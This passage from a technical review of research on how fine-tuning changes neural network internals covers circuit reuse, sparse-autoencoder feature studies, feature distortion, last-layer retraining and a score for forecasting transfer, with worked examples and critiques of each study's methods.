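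| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 1%. The old circuit therefore accounts for nearly 90% of the accuracy of the arithmetic models, and it works better in them than it did in Llama-7B. However, a new search of those models found circuits of 175 heads, which contained roughly the original 72 and performed the same four functions. It is fair to describe this result either as the same circuit or as a circuit more than twice the size.

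They introduced cross-model activation patching to see which step had improved. They ran the fine-tuned model on a prompt and saved the output of one group of heads, then ran Llama-7B on the same prompt with the saved output in place of its own and measured the accuracy. Llama-7B did as well as an arithmetic model when given the output of that model's value fetchers. The position transmitters' output also improved Llama-7B's accuracy a good deal, but not as much.

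The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their output already contains any improvements from earlier heads in the fine-tuned model. Copying that output therefore doesn't necessarily show where the improvement began. The result for the transmitters is more informative because Llama-7B's own value fetchers could use position information from another model. This should have failed if arithmetic training had created a new internal code for position.

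Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models. Their choice of task also introduces some selection bias. Training on arithmetic could improve entity tracking only by changing something that both tasks use, so we would most expect to find a shared mechanism in a case of positive transfer like this one.

### Features before and after adaptation

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. They adapted CLIP with MaPLe, which freezes all of CLIP's weights and learns a few extra tokens that the model receives with each image and text.

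Adaptation might help in two ways. It might activate informative features that were silent before, or it might connect the features that were already active to the right classes. Lim and colleagues trained an SAE with 49,152 features on a late layer of the original CLIP and applied it to both the original and adapted models. For each class, they listed the most frequently active features and counted how many moved between the top of the list and well outside it after adaptation.

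On a dataset of flowers, adaptation raised accuracy from 56% to 88%. About 11 of the top features for each class were the same before and after, and an average of 0.01 per class were new. Most of the 11 datasets showed this pattern. The clear exception was EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, where accuracy rose from 43% to 73% and about four of the top features per class were new. When the researchers kept only the top features in both versions, the adapted one classified better with the same number of features. They conclude that adaptation mostly remaps existing features to classes.

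The method makes this finding more likely, because frozen weights leave little room to build new features and an SAE trained on the original model has no latent for a feature that model lacked. Lim and colleagues leave full fine-tuning to future work.

They also trained on half the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested the other half separately. Accuracy on the training classes rose in all 11, but in four the adapted model did worse than plain CLIP on the remaining classes. On these, accuracy fell from 66% to 61% for car models and from 62% to 56% for satellite images. A model can keep its features and still transfer badly, because connections that suit one set of classes may be wrong for another.

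Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. Separate copies were trained on four tasks, including school mathematics, logical inference and the refusal of harmful requests. Chopra compared the copies with the original model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, the activations at layer 22 of 26 still had a similarity of 0.960 to the originals, but the SAE feature strengths computed from them had a similarity of only 0.557 (0.509 in the paper's introduction). At layer 7 the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

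Both measurements can be right. Suppose the activations are (10, 1, 0) before training and (10, 0, 1) after, and that the first number is about 10 for every input. Their cosine similarity is 0.99 because the 10 dominates. An SAE typically subtracts a constant offset before computing features, which here leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0. A high similarity between raw activations is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little. The SAE figure can also overstate the change, because the SAEs in this study set any feature below a threshold to zero. A feature whose strength drops from just above the threshold to just below it counts as lost.

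The study has several other limitations. Google had already trained this version of Gemma to follow instructions, so Chopra measured the effect of a further round of fine-tuning. Chopra kept the SAEs fixed and treats any change in their output as a real change in the model, but the SAEs may just fit the new activations less well. The study also reports no task scores, so it is unclear whether the changed features had anything to do with what the model learned.

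Chopra claims that training the model to refuse harmful requests disturbs the early layers more than other training does, but this looks like an artefact of the analysis. The evidence is that 30 features switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. However, the analysis keeps ten features for every direction of change it flags as unusual, and it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity scores don't support the claim either. At layer 7, the SAE features of the refusal model stayed slightly closer to the originals (0.898) than those of the mathematics model (0.894) or the inference model (0.874).

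### New connections in arithmetic circuits

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge to the idea of reuse in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They object that earlier studies chose tasks the pretrained model could already do, which left little for fine-tuning to build. They instead chose arithmetic tasks that Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, does badly. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18% to about 80% on sums with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to over 90% on continuing number sequences.

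Their circuits consist of nodes, which are attention heads and MLPs, and edges, which are the connections between them. To score an edge, they ran the model on a problem and on an altered version, for instance with the plus sign changed to a minus. They then estimated how much the loss would change if that edge alone carried the activations from the altered version:

score ≈ | (e′ − e) · ḡ |.

Here e and e′ are the activations on the edge in the original and altered runs, and ḡ is the average gradient of the loss at several points between them. The top 5% of edges form the circuit. The researchers repeated this at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit, as a share of the number in the original circuit.

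Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The early layers changed least, and most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers. The changes became smaller as accuracy levelled off. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar results, as did two larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components, and they use the changed edges to decide which layers to train most.

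The high ratio of edge changes to node changes partly reflects how they are counted. A head that loses five of its ten connections and gains five others is still in the circuit, so this counts as ten edge changes and no node changes. Edges near the 5% cut-off can also drop in or out after small changes in their scores. To check for this noise, the researchers altered between 10% and 90% of the problems and searched for the circuits again. The circuits of the pretrained and fine-tuned models changed much less than those of an untrained network, so the edge changes seen after fine-tuning are unlikely to be all noise.

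### How far the results conflict

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five things that two circuits can share: their function, their position in the network, the point in training at which they appear, their relations to other components, and their geometry. Circuits can share some of these and not others. In nine training runs of each of four small models, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token appeared at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 steps, but not reliably in the same places in the network. Prakash and colleagues show that function and position survived fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues show that relations between components changed, so their findings do not contradict each other.

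The two teams also measured circuits in ways that favour their own conclusions. Prakash and colleagues let the circuit grow, so new heads appeared as additions to an old mechanism. Wang and colleagues fixed its size at 5% of the edges, so each new edge displaced another, even if the displaced edge still worked as well as before. Part of what Wang and colleagues describe as a new circuit could therefore be an old one with stronger parts added. They could have tested this as Prakash and colleagues did, by removing everything outside the old circuit from the fine-tuned model and measuring the remaining accuracy, but they did not report doing so.

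The two SAE studies are easier to reconcile. Lim and colleagues looked only at the features most often active for each class, whereas Chopra compared the strengths of all features on every token. The most often active features can stay the same even when feature strengths change a great deal. Chopra's lower figures are also not evidence of new features, because a fixed SAE can only detect changes in how a model uses its old ones.

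The amount of training clearly matters, but it does not explain the difference between the two circuit studies. In Chopra's inference model, the similarity of SAE features at layer 22 fell from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000. A higher learning rate changed the counting models more, possibly losing features that would have helped elsewhere. Yet both circuit studies found little difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the number of weights that training can change seems to matter less than one might think.

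The remaining explanation, which Wang and colleagues prefer, is that models build more new mechanisms when the task is new to them. The counting experiments support this, since Jain and colleagues varied earlier practice directly and the resulting mechanism changed. The EuroSAT results also support it, since satellite images are quite unlike ordinary photographs. But a low score before adaptation doesn't reliably show that a task is new to the model. CLIP recognised only 22% of aircraft types, half its score on satellite images, and adaptation raised this to 31% with practically no new features among the top-ranked ones. On flowers it gained 32 points, again with practically no new top-ranked features.

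A model may reuse existing circuits to learn arithmetic it could barely do before fine-tuning. Pythia-1.4B initially solved under 1% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Wang and colleagues merged its circuit for addition and subtraction with its circuit for multiplication and division, and found that 69 of the merged circuit's 100 most important edges were also among the top 100 for the two-step task. The two single-step circuits shared 51 of their top 100 edges with each other, so some of that overlap is common to arithmetic prompts in general.

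A developer's labels for a pretrained model's features will probably remain useful after light fine-tuning on familiar kinds of data, although the only direct evidence comes from a method that froze the weights. Her diagram of how the model's components connect is less likely to hold, so she needs to check it again after fine-tuning, especially in the middle layers. If the model scores badly on her task before fine-tuning, she still has to find out whether it lacks the features the task requires.

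## Whether poor transfer comes from missing features or from misuse of good ones

A classifier will do badly in new hospitals if it never learned to represent lesions, or if it represents them but relies on the hospital marker. The first problem requires new pretraining data, because no change to the output layer can make use of a feature the network doesn't have. The second requires only a different way of fine-tuning, which is much less work. A developer can't tell from the score which problem she has. A better test is to freeze the network and train a new output layer on its features, using data in which the marker no longer predicts the disease. If the new layer does well, the features were there; otherwise, they are missing or exist in a form that a linear layer cannot read.

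### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

To adapt a pretrained image network, developers usually replace its output layer, since the new task has its own categories. This new layer, the head, starts with random weights. The developers can then train the whole network, or freeze everything below the head and train only the head. The cheaper option goes by the name of linear probing, because the head is then a probe in the sense used earlier. Training the whole network normally scores higher on data like the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that it often scores lower on out-of-distribution data, and they explained why using a model with only two layers:

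f(x) = vᵀBx.

The matrix B turns the input x into features, and the head v turns the features into a prediction. Write r = y − vᵀBx for the error on a training example with correct answer y. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, makes these changes:

B ← B + 2η r v xᵀ

v ← v + 2η r Bx.

Suppose a test input u is orthogonal to every training input x, so that xᵀu = 0. A training step changes its features, Bu, by 2η r v (xᵀu) = 0, so they stay as pretraining left them however long training lasts. But the prediction for u is vᵀBu, and training also changes v. As a result, v is fitted to the altered features of the training inputs but applied to the unaltered features of u. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

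Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is always 2(x₁ + x₂) and pretraining has found the perfect feature, B = (1, 1). The only training example is x = (1, 0), with answer 2. Linear probing sets v to 2, which also gives the right answer for the unseen input (0, 1). Full fine-tuning from v = 0 increases both v and the first entry of B until their product is 2. With very small steps, the square of that entry minus the square of v stays at its initial value of 1, so training ends with the entry at about 1.60 and v at about 1.25. The second entry of B is still 1, so the model predicts about 1.25 for (0, 1) instead of 2, even though it started with a perfect feature and fits the training data perfectly.

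The damage comes from starting with a bad head. Kumar and colleagues prove that the out-of-distribution error has a lower bound at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid it. The bound grows with

φ² = | (v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)² |,

which measures how far the initial head v₀ is from the ideal head v\*. This suggests training the head first and then the whole network. In the small case, probing gives v = 2 and the training error r becomes zero. Both update rules contain r as a factor, so the second phase changes nothing and the prediction for (0, 1) stays correct. With imperfect features some error remains after probing, and B still moves. The proof that training the head first prevents the damage covers only perfect features.

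Kumar and colleagues then fine-tuned real networks on six image datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. For instance, one network was trained on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings, and another was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

| What they trained | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
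| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from three of the ten test sets, where the differences are 18 to 24 points. Training the whole network did better than training the head alone on two sets that closely resemble the training data. It also did better when starting from a network with worse features (71% against 66% on new kinds of animals). Both results fit the theory, which predicts that training the whole network does harm only when the pretrained features are good and the test data are quite different from the training data.

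The feature measurements give more mixed support. Full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution animal images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167, about a tenth less. This difference is small given that the simple model predicts no movement in unseen directions, although real test images share many directions with the training images. Training the head first cut both figures by a factor of nearly 20.

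Training the head first looks less effective in later comparisons. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for several ways of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training the head first averages 54% on four shifted test sets, compared with 60% for LoRA and 61% for mixing the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. The paper's own method trains linear classifiers on SAE features instead of raw activations. With the image model DINOv2, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 points on three of the shifted sets but lowered it by 9 points on artistic renditions, so the average over the four fell slightly.

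Protecting features can also hurt transfer, because a task may need new ones. A compromise is to train the inner layers with a smaller learning rate than the outer ones, which *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses mathematically. In its experiments, training the head first distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning did. If the pretrained features can't solve the task, even the best head leaves a large error, so the second phase of training changes the features a lot. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) trace part of the outcome to the start of pretraining. In their theory, smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network both reuse its features and refine them later.

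### Retraining only the last layer

Fine-tuning can distort features, but a network can also have good features and rely on the wrong ones, as the marker model does. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. They trained one network on a version in which the background always matched. It learned to recognise the birds but still relied on the background. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, it scored 38%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its lowest accuracy for either type of bird was 94%.

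Their remedy is to train a network as usual on the unbalanced data, then discard its last layer and train a new one on a small balanced set, in which every combination of label and cue is equally common, while the other layers stay frozen. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the model handles worst. The first two datasets here contain images, and the last two contain text, for which they used BERT, a small language model from 2018.

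| Task | Spurious cue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land bird | background | 75% → 93% | 98% → 94% |
| Blond hair or not | gender | 47% → 88% | 95% → 91% |
| Does one sentence contradict another? | words such as "no" | 66% → 75% | 83% → 82% |
| Is a comment toxic? | mention of a social group | 56% → 70% | 92% → 87% |

The averages fall because they reflect the mix of groups in the training data, where the cue is useful. The worst-group scores are within about 3 points of the leading method at the time, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. So in these tasks most of the problem was how the network weighted its features. The improvement is smaller on contradictions, where the retrained model still gets a quarter of the worst group wrong, so the features may be part of the problem.

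For the hospital classifier, the developer would collect a few scans of all four kinds in equal numbers and refit the two weights. The marker is unrelated to the disease in these scans, so the least-squares solution gives the marker a weight of 0 and the lesion a weight of 1. Accuracy in the new hospitals rises from 50% to 100%. She needs scans in which the marker and the lesion disagree, because the two weights cannot be determined separately from the original data. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which pneumonia classifiers relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals include in chest X-rays.

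The example also holds only if the classifier learned about lesions, and a cue that perfectly predicts the label can prevent that. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit in the top half, which perfectly predicted the label, and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the bottom half showed a coat or a dress, a new last layer could tell the two apart, even though the original network had misclassified every image in its worst group. When it showed a car or a truck, which are harder to distinguish, a new last layer could not do this well. Reducing the digit's reliability from 100% to 99% was enough to make the car-truck distinction recoverable. Even a few exceptions to the cue in the training data can therefore make it much easier to recover the feature a developer wants.

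Earlier researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using the same four tasks and again using BERT for the text. They found no improvement over ordinary training when the two datasets had the same balance of groups, and large improvements when the retraining data were better balanced. On the bird and toxic-comment tasks, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining closely tracked that of ordinary training on data of the same size and balance (a correlation above 0.9). So most of the improvement comes from the balanced data, and retraining only the last layer is a way to use them with little compute. The result is still consistent with the diagnosis that the network misuses good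 features, because a new layer on frozen features can succeed only if those features are good enough. But the remedy requires only knowledge of which groups to balance, with no understanding of the network's internals.

### Which layers to tune for which kind of change

Sometimes the developer has a small labelled sample from the new setting. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied which part of an image network to train on such a sample. They tuned one block of layers at a time and froze the rest.

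The best block to tune depended on what had changed. Tuning the first block worked best for blurred or noisy images, beating tuning the whole network by almost 3 points on average. A middle block was best for new varieties of familiar categories, such as different vegetables. The last layer was best for changes in how features relate to labels, including the removal of a spurious cue. Lee and colleagues reason that a shift usually alters one part of the process that produces the data, so it is best to use a small sample to tune only the matching part of the network. Training the other layers on so few examples overwrites what was already right.

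Their medical test contrasts with the hospital marker. It used images from several hospitals, which differed mainly in lighting. Without fine-tuning, accuracy in the new hospital was 86.2%. Tuning the whole network raised it to 92.3%, tuning only the last layer to 90.1%, and tuning only the embedding layer, which first processes the pixels, to 95.6%. A developer who blamed misweighted features for every failure in a new hospital would have tuned only the last layer and gained less than half as much as from tuning the embedding layer. On satellite images from new regions, however, tuning the last three layers reached 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for the whole network and 36.0% for the embedding layer.

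These comparisons are slightly biased towards selective tuning, because choosing the best of several blocks after seeing the scores gives it more chances than full fine-tuning. Its advantage also shrank as the sample grew. When Lee and colleagues chose the layers automatically by gradient size, selective tuning still beat full fine-tuning but did not beat a good choice by hand. The developer needs only a reasonable guess about what changed, and does not have to find the components that cause a behaviour.

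### What carries over to language models

Kumar and colleagues' explanation depends on a badly initialised head. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of a chatbot keeps the output layer from pretraining, so the main source of distortion in their theory is absent. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) treats a pretrained language model with a new random head as a separate problem, to which existing results do not directly apply. The risk of distortion is greatest when developers replace the head, for instance to turn a language model into a classifier. It is an open question whether training the head first also helps a large language model.

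Ordinary fine-tuning may also preserve a language model's early features. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much each layer's weights changed and found the largest changes in the late layers. The gradient weakens as it passes back through the network, so the early layers behave almost as if they were frozen. Replacing early or late layers lowered performance, while replacing middle layers occasionally improved it slightly. These results show where fine-tuning acts, but they do not test whether different shifts require tuning different layers, as they do in image networks.

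In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't distort the model's features. Comparing it with fine-tuning therefore gives a rough check on whether distortion explains poor transfer in language models. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models an artificial language by each method, then tested them on five other languages at increasing distances from it. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the original language. On the other five languages, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the nearest. In-context learning should have done better on those five if distorted features were the main obstacle. The check isn't decisive, because in-context learning has other weaknesses, such as sensitivity to which tokens the language uses.

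Fine-tuning does some damage, which developers can reduce by changing the training objective. In *LP-SFT* (2026), fine-tuning on a mixture of domains with the usual objectives lowered a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 80.5% to about 78%. An objective intended to preserve plausible alternative answers kept the score at 80.05%. Any method that protects features by examining them would have to improve on that score, and only about half a point remains to be recovered.

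### Facts that a model can recall but not use

The most detailed recent evidence of misuse in language models comes from training them on new facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models answered at most 6% of questions about these facts. The researchers then asked questions that combine two facts. For example, the models were trained on the facts that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. After training on 1,000 biomedical facts, the models recalled about 99% of them individually but answered only 8 to 18% of the combined questions.

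Dai and colleagues used a procedure they call self-patching to test whether the models lacked the necessary features or failed to use the ones they had.

1. They run the fine-tuned model on a combined question and save the residual stream at the words for the first entity ("embryo") after one layer.
2. They run the same question again and write the saved activations into a different layer at the same words.
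3. They let the remaining layers finish and check the answer.
4. They repeat this for every pair of layers.

The activations come from the same model and the same question, so the procedure adds no information and only changes the layer at which existing information is available. The three Qwen models had the following results on the biomedical questions.

| Model | No change | Activations from an unrelated fact | Prompt to reason in steps | Best pair of layers |
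|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 15% | 13% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11% | 18% | 29% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 19% | 39% | 50% |

The last column overstates the case. Dai and colleagues counted a question as solved if any pair of layers produced the right answer, which gave the 36-layer 3B model 1,296 attempts at each question. The test with unrelated facts allowed swaps only within the same layer, so it had 36 attempts. A fairer comparison would have given both the same number. Even with this generous count, about half of the biomedical questions and more than two-thirds of the academic ones remained unsolved.

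The successful patches moved activations from early or late layers into the middle layers. Activations from the simple question about the first fact worked in much the same pairs of layers as those from the combined question (a correlation of 0.80), which suggests that the patch carries the memorised fact and doesn't just happen to disturb the model in a helpful way. Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores a new fact wherever it most easily lowers the loss, while the model combines facts in its middle layers. Once the model can recall the fact, the loss is close to zero, so there is almost no gradient left to make the fact available in the middle layers.

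They turned this diagnosis into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation. It adds a second term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · ‖hₘ − hₛ‖² / ‖hₛ‖².

Here hₘ is the activation at the entity's words in a layer halfway up the model, and hₛ is the activation three-quarters of the way up. Training treats hₛ as a fixed target, so the term pulls hₘ towards hₛ. The model needs no patching when it answers questions, and its training includes no combined questions.

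With λ = 1, accuracy on the combined questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B. The gains in two Llama models were smaller, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. All four models still recalled about 98% or more of the individual facts, and all 12 paired runs improved. These results are better evidence for the diagnosis than the patching scores, because the researchers fixed one pair of layers in advance for each model except Qwen2.5-3B, where they chose the pair in a pilot. Applying the same term to the words just before the entity had no effect.

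One control does not fit this explanation as well. Pulling layer 18 of the 3B model towards the earlier layer 11 gave 15.9%, and pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3%. If the main problem were that facts sit too late in the model, one would expect the direction to matter more. The successful patches from early layers may explain why the two results are similar, but making these layers more alike may also help for some other reason.

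The practical gain is modest too. After the new training, the models still get more than four-fifths of the combined questions wrong. Asking the ordinary fine-tuned 3B model to reason in steps gave 29% accuracy, well above the 19% from the new method, though the 1.5B model did better with the new method (17% against 13%). Prompting also cut the 3B model's accuracy from 80% to 39% on another type of question, about what two entities have in common, partly because the researchers marked answers without the required label as wrong. Dai and colleagues compared their method with plain fine-tuning, but a developer who never looks inside the model would probably add some combined questions to the training data first. Comparing the method with that approach would show more clearly how much the diagnosis helps.

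### When the representation really is missing

Fine-tuning cannot always supply what pretraining left out, even with the right data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in random starting weights and data order. The pretraining data contained statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but no coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. The training examples used either only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

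The pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, and the median model reached 89% accuracy on the kind of question it had trained on. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. To find out whether the internal map of the cities caused the difference, Yang and Park added the true coordinates to the activations throughout training, which raised accuracy from 17% to 90%. Adding shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also trained two poor models to match a good model's activations after the fifth of its six layers, which raised the accuracy of both to nearly 30%. Training a poor model to match the good model's outputs did not help.

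They also pretrained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, so each model formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on the missing relations did not join the maps. Accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at about 11%, and none of the 25 runs rose clearly above chance. Matching the models' activations to those of a model with a single map did help. In this case, more fine-tuning data was not enough, and the developer needed either different pretraining or a donor model that already had the right representation.

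These models are tiny and their subject is unusually tidy, but part of the result also holds in the Pythia language models. In a 160-million-parameter model, copying activations from a strong pretraining run into a weak one raised accuracy on out-of-distribution two-step questions from 26% to 40%, compared with a control that copied the model's own activations. The copying helped only in the deep layers.

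A developer wants to know which kind of model she has before she pays for fine-tuning, but pretraining loss is a poor guide. Of the 27 city models with the lowest loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalised best. A linear probe of the pretrained activations did better, but its top tenth still included only 7 of those 15.

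## Whether features can forecast transfer and choose training data

Before fine-tuning a model on mathematics, a developer would want to predict how the training will affect its answers on law or engineering, and to decide which mathematics examples to use. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features might help with both if they are more informative than a quick look at the data or a random sample.

### A score for the side effects of fine-tuning

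Zhang and colleagues propose the SAE-based Transferability Score (STS), which relies on a similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning. If worked examples in a prompt change the same features as fine-tuning on those examples, a developer can predict which features will change before fine-tuning the model. The developer computes the score in two steps, both on the original model.

1. She takes questions x from the planned training data and runs the model on each question twice, once alone and once after two worked examples from the same data. She then keeps the set D of N features whose strengths z change the most:

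   D = the N features j with the largest E[ (zⱼ(examples, x) − zⱼ(x))² ].

2. She takes questions u from another subject and measures how strongly they involve the features in D. One version of the score adds up the strengths, and the other adds up the changes that worked examples from that other subject produce:

   STS_act = E[ Σ zⱼ(u) ]

   STS_ICL = E[ Σ (zⱼ(examples, u) − zⱼ(u))² ],

   where both sums run over the features in D.

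Here is the calculation for an invented model with four features and N = 2. Each cell gives a feature's strength when the model sees a question alone and when it sees the question after worked examples.

| Feature | Mathematics question | Engineering question | Law question |
|---|---|---|---|
| equation | 2 → 5 | 4 → 7 | 0 → 0 |
| checking a result | 0 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| legal term | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 9 |
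| greeting | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The squared changes on the mathematics question are 9, 4, 0 and 1, so D contains "equation" and "checking a result". STS_act is 4 + 1 = 5 for engineering and 0 + 1 = 1 for law. STS_ICL is 3² + 1² = 10 for engineering and 0² + 1² = 1 for law. On both scores, the developer should expect mathematics training to affect engineering more than law. The "legal term" feature responds strongly to legal examples but is not in D, because the mathematics examples did not change it.

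### How well the score matched real changes

The main test used LIMO, the set of 817 mathematics problems, with N = 100. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of the 100 features that the worked examples shifted most were also among the 100 that fine-tuning shifted most. The SAE had 28,672 features, so two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average. The overlap was 62 for a dataset of programming problems and 57 for a dataset of conversations about men's mental health.

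These features do relate to mathematics. A language model that had to label each one as mathematics, code or dialogue chose mathematics for 93%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a few added layers that could act only through 3,000 forecast features at each of five layers, which raised a mathematics score from 74.7% to 76.9%. With random features, the score fell slightly to 74.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.3%, so the forecast features account for some, but not most, of what the model learned.

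The researchers then compared the score with the size of the change on MMLU-Pro subjects. These are the correlations for the three models they trained on LIMO, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Model | STS_act | STS_ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.60 | 0.77 |

STS_ICL, the version based on worked examples, is the steadier of the two, and its correlations are all above 0.7. In Qwen, the correlation was 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on the health conversations.

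These figures are less certain than they look. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, but for the main comparison Zhang and colleagues selected four "with the largest and smallest performance shifts", which could mean four subjects in total or four from each end. Leaving out the middle of a range raises a correlation. If the scores and changes follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.78 among the selected subjects corresponds to about 0.69 among all 14 if they used four from each end, or about 0.6 if they used two. The reported margins of 0.01 to 0.03 come from repeating the calculation on the same subjects, so they don't include the much larger uncertainty from having so few subjects. With eight subjects, a measured correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

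Engineering also dominates the results. It fell by 12.0 points in Llama, where no other subject fell by more than 5.7, and by 9.3 points in Gemma, where no other subject fell by more than 3.7. Across all 14 subjects, a crude score of 1 for engineering and 0 for every other subject would correlate with the size of the changes at 0.82 in Llama and 0.92 in Gemma, at least as high as the correlations for STS_ICL. Qwen is the best test of the three because its changes are spread more evenly.

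A person could also have guessed much of the pattern from how much calculation each subject involves. Engineering, physics and chemistry involve a lot, and they were the three most affected subjects in both Llama and Qwen. The same guess would have failed for Gemma, where physics and chemistry barely changed. A forecast based on a model's internals would be most useful if it caught such differences between models, so it would help to see the comparison for every subject in each model, with a language model's guess as a baseline.

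### Size without direction

Sums of strengths or squares cannot be negative, so the score forecasts only how much performance on a subject will change, not whether it will improve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the size informative because nearly every subject got worse in their experiments, including all 14 in Llama. Qwen lost 2.9 points on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, although it gained 6.6 points on a different mathematics test. In this setting, a developer can read a high score as a warning of a large drop in performance.

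In other settings, a researcher can't tell from the score whether training will help or hurt. Arithmetic training raised Llama-7B's accuracy on the box-tracking task from 66% to 82%, but a high score before that training would have been equally consistent with a 16-point fall. Someone who hopes for positive transfer has to find out the direction first by another method.

The alternative to forecasting that takes the least compute is often to train the model and test it. LIMO is small enough that this takes little compute, and the test measures both the size and the direction of transfer. Forecasting would save much more compute on a dataset of millions of examples, but nobody knows yet whether two worked examples can represent such a dataset.

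### Scores that use no SAE

Transferability scores are older than SAEs for language models. LEEP measures how well a classifier's outputs for its old categories predict the labels of a new task. LogME measures how probable the new labels are under a linear model on the frozen features, averaged over the linear model's possible weights. Both take much less computing than fine-tuning, and developers use them to choose between pretrained models or tasks. *ETran* (2023), which presents a later score, describes the common principle as the compatibility of features with labels. It also notes that fine-tuning shifts the features and that the scores do not compensate for this.

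STS tries to forecast that shift, whereas LogME estimates how well a model will do on law after training on law. LogME gives the same number for law whether the developer plans to train on mathematics or on poetry, because its formula does not include the planned training data. It is therefore not a direct alternative to STS for forecasting side effects. Zhang and colleagues did not test LogME or LEEP.

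They tested several simpler measures on Qwen. The similarity between the model's activations on the training data and on each subject had a correlation of only 0.11 with the changes. Predictions from raw activations and from all SAE features had correlations of 0.03 and 0.08, compared with 0.79 for STS. The similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning reached 0.61, but a developer can compute it only after fine-tuning the model. So general resemblance between subjects predicts the changes poorly, and the step that finds the shifted features seems to matter.

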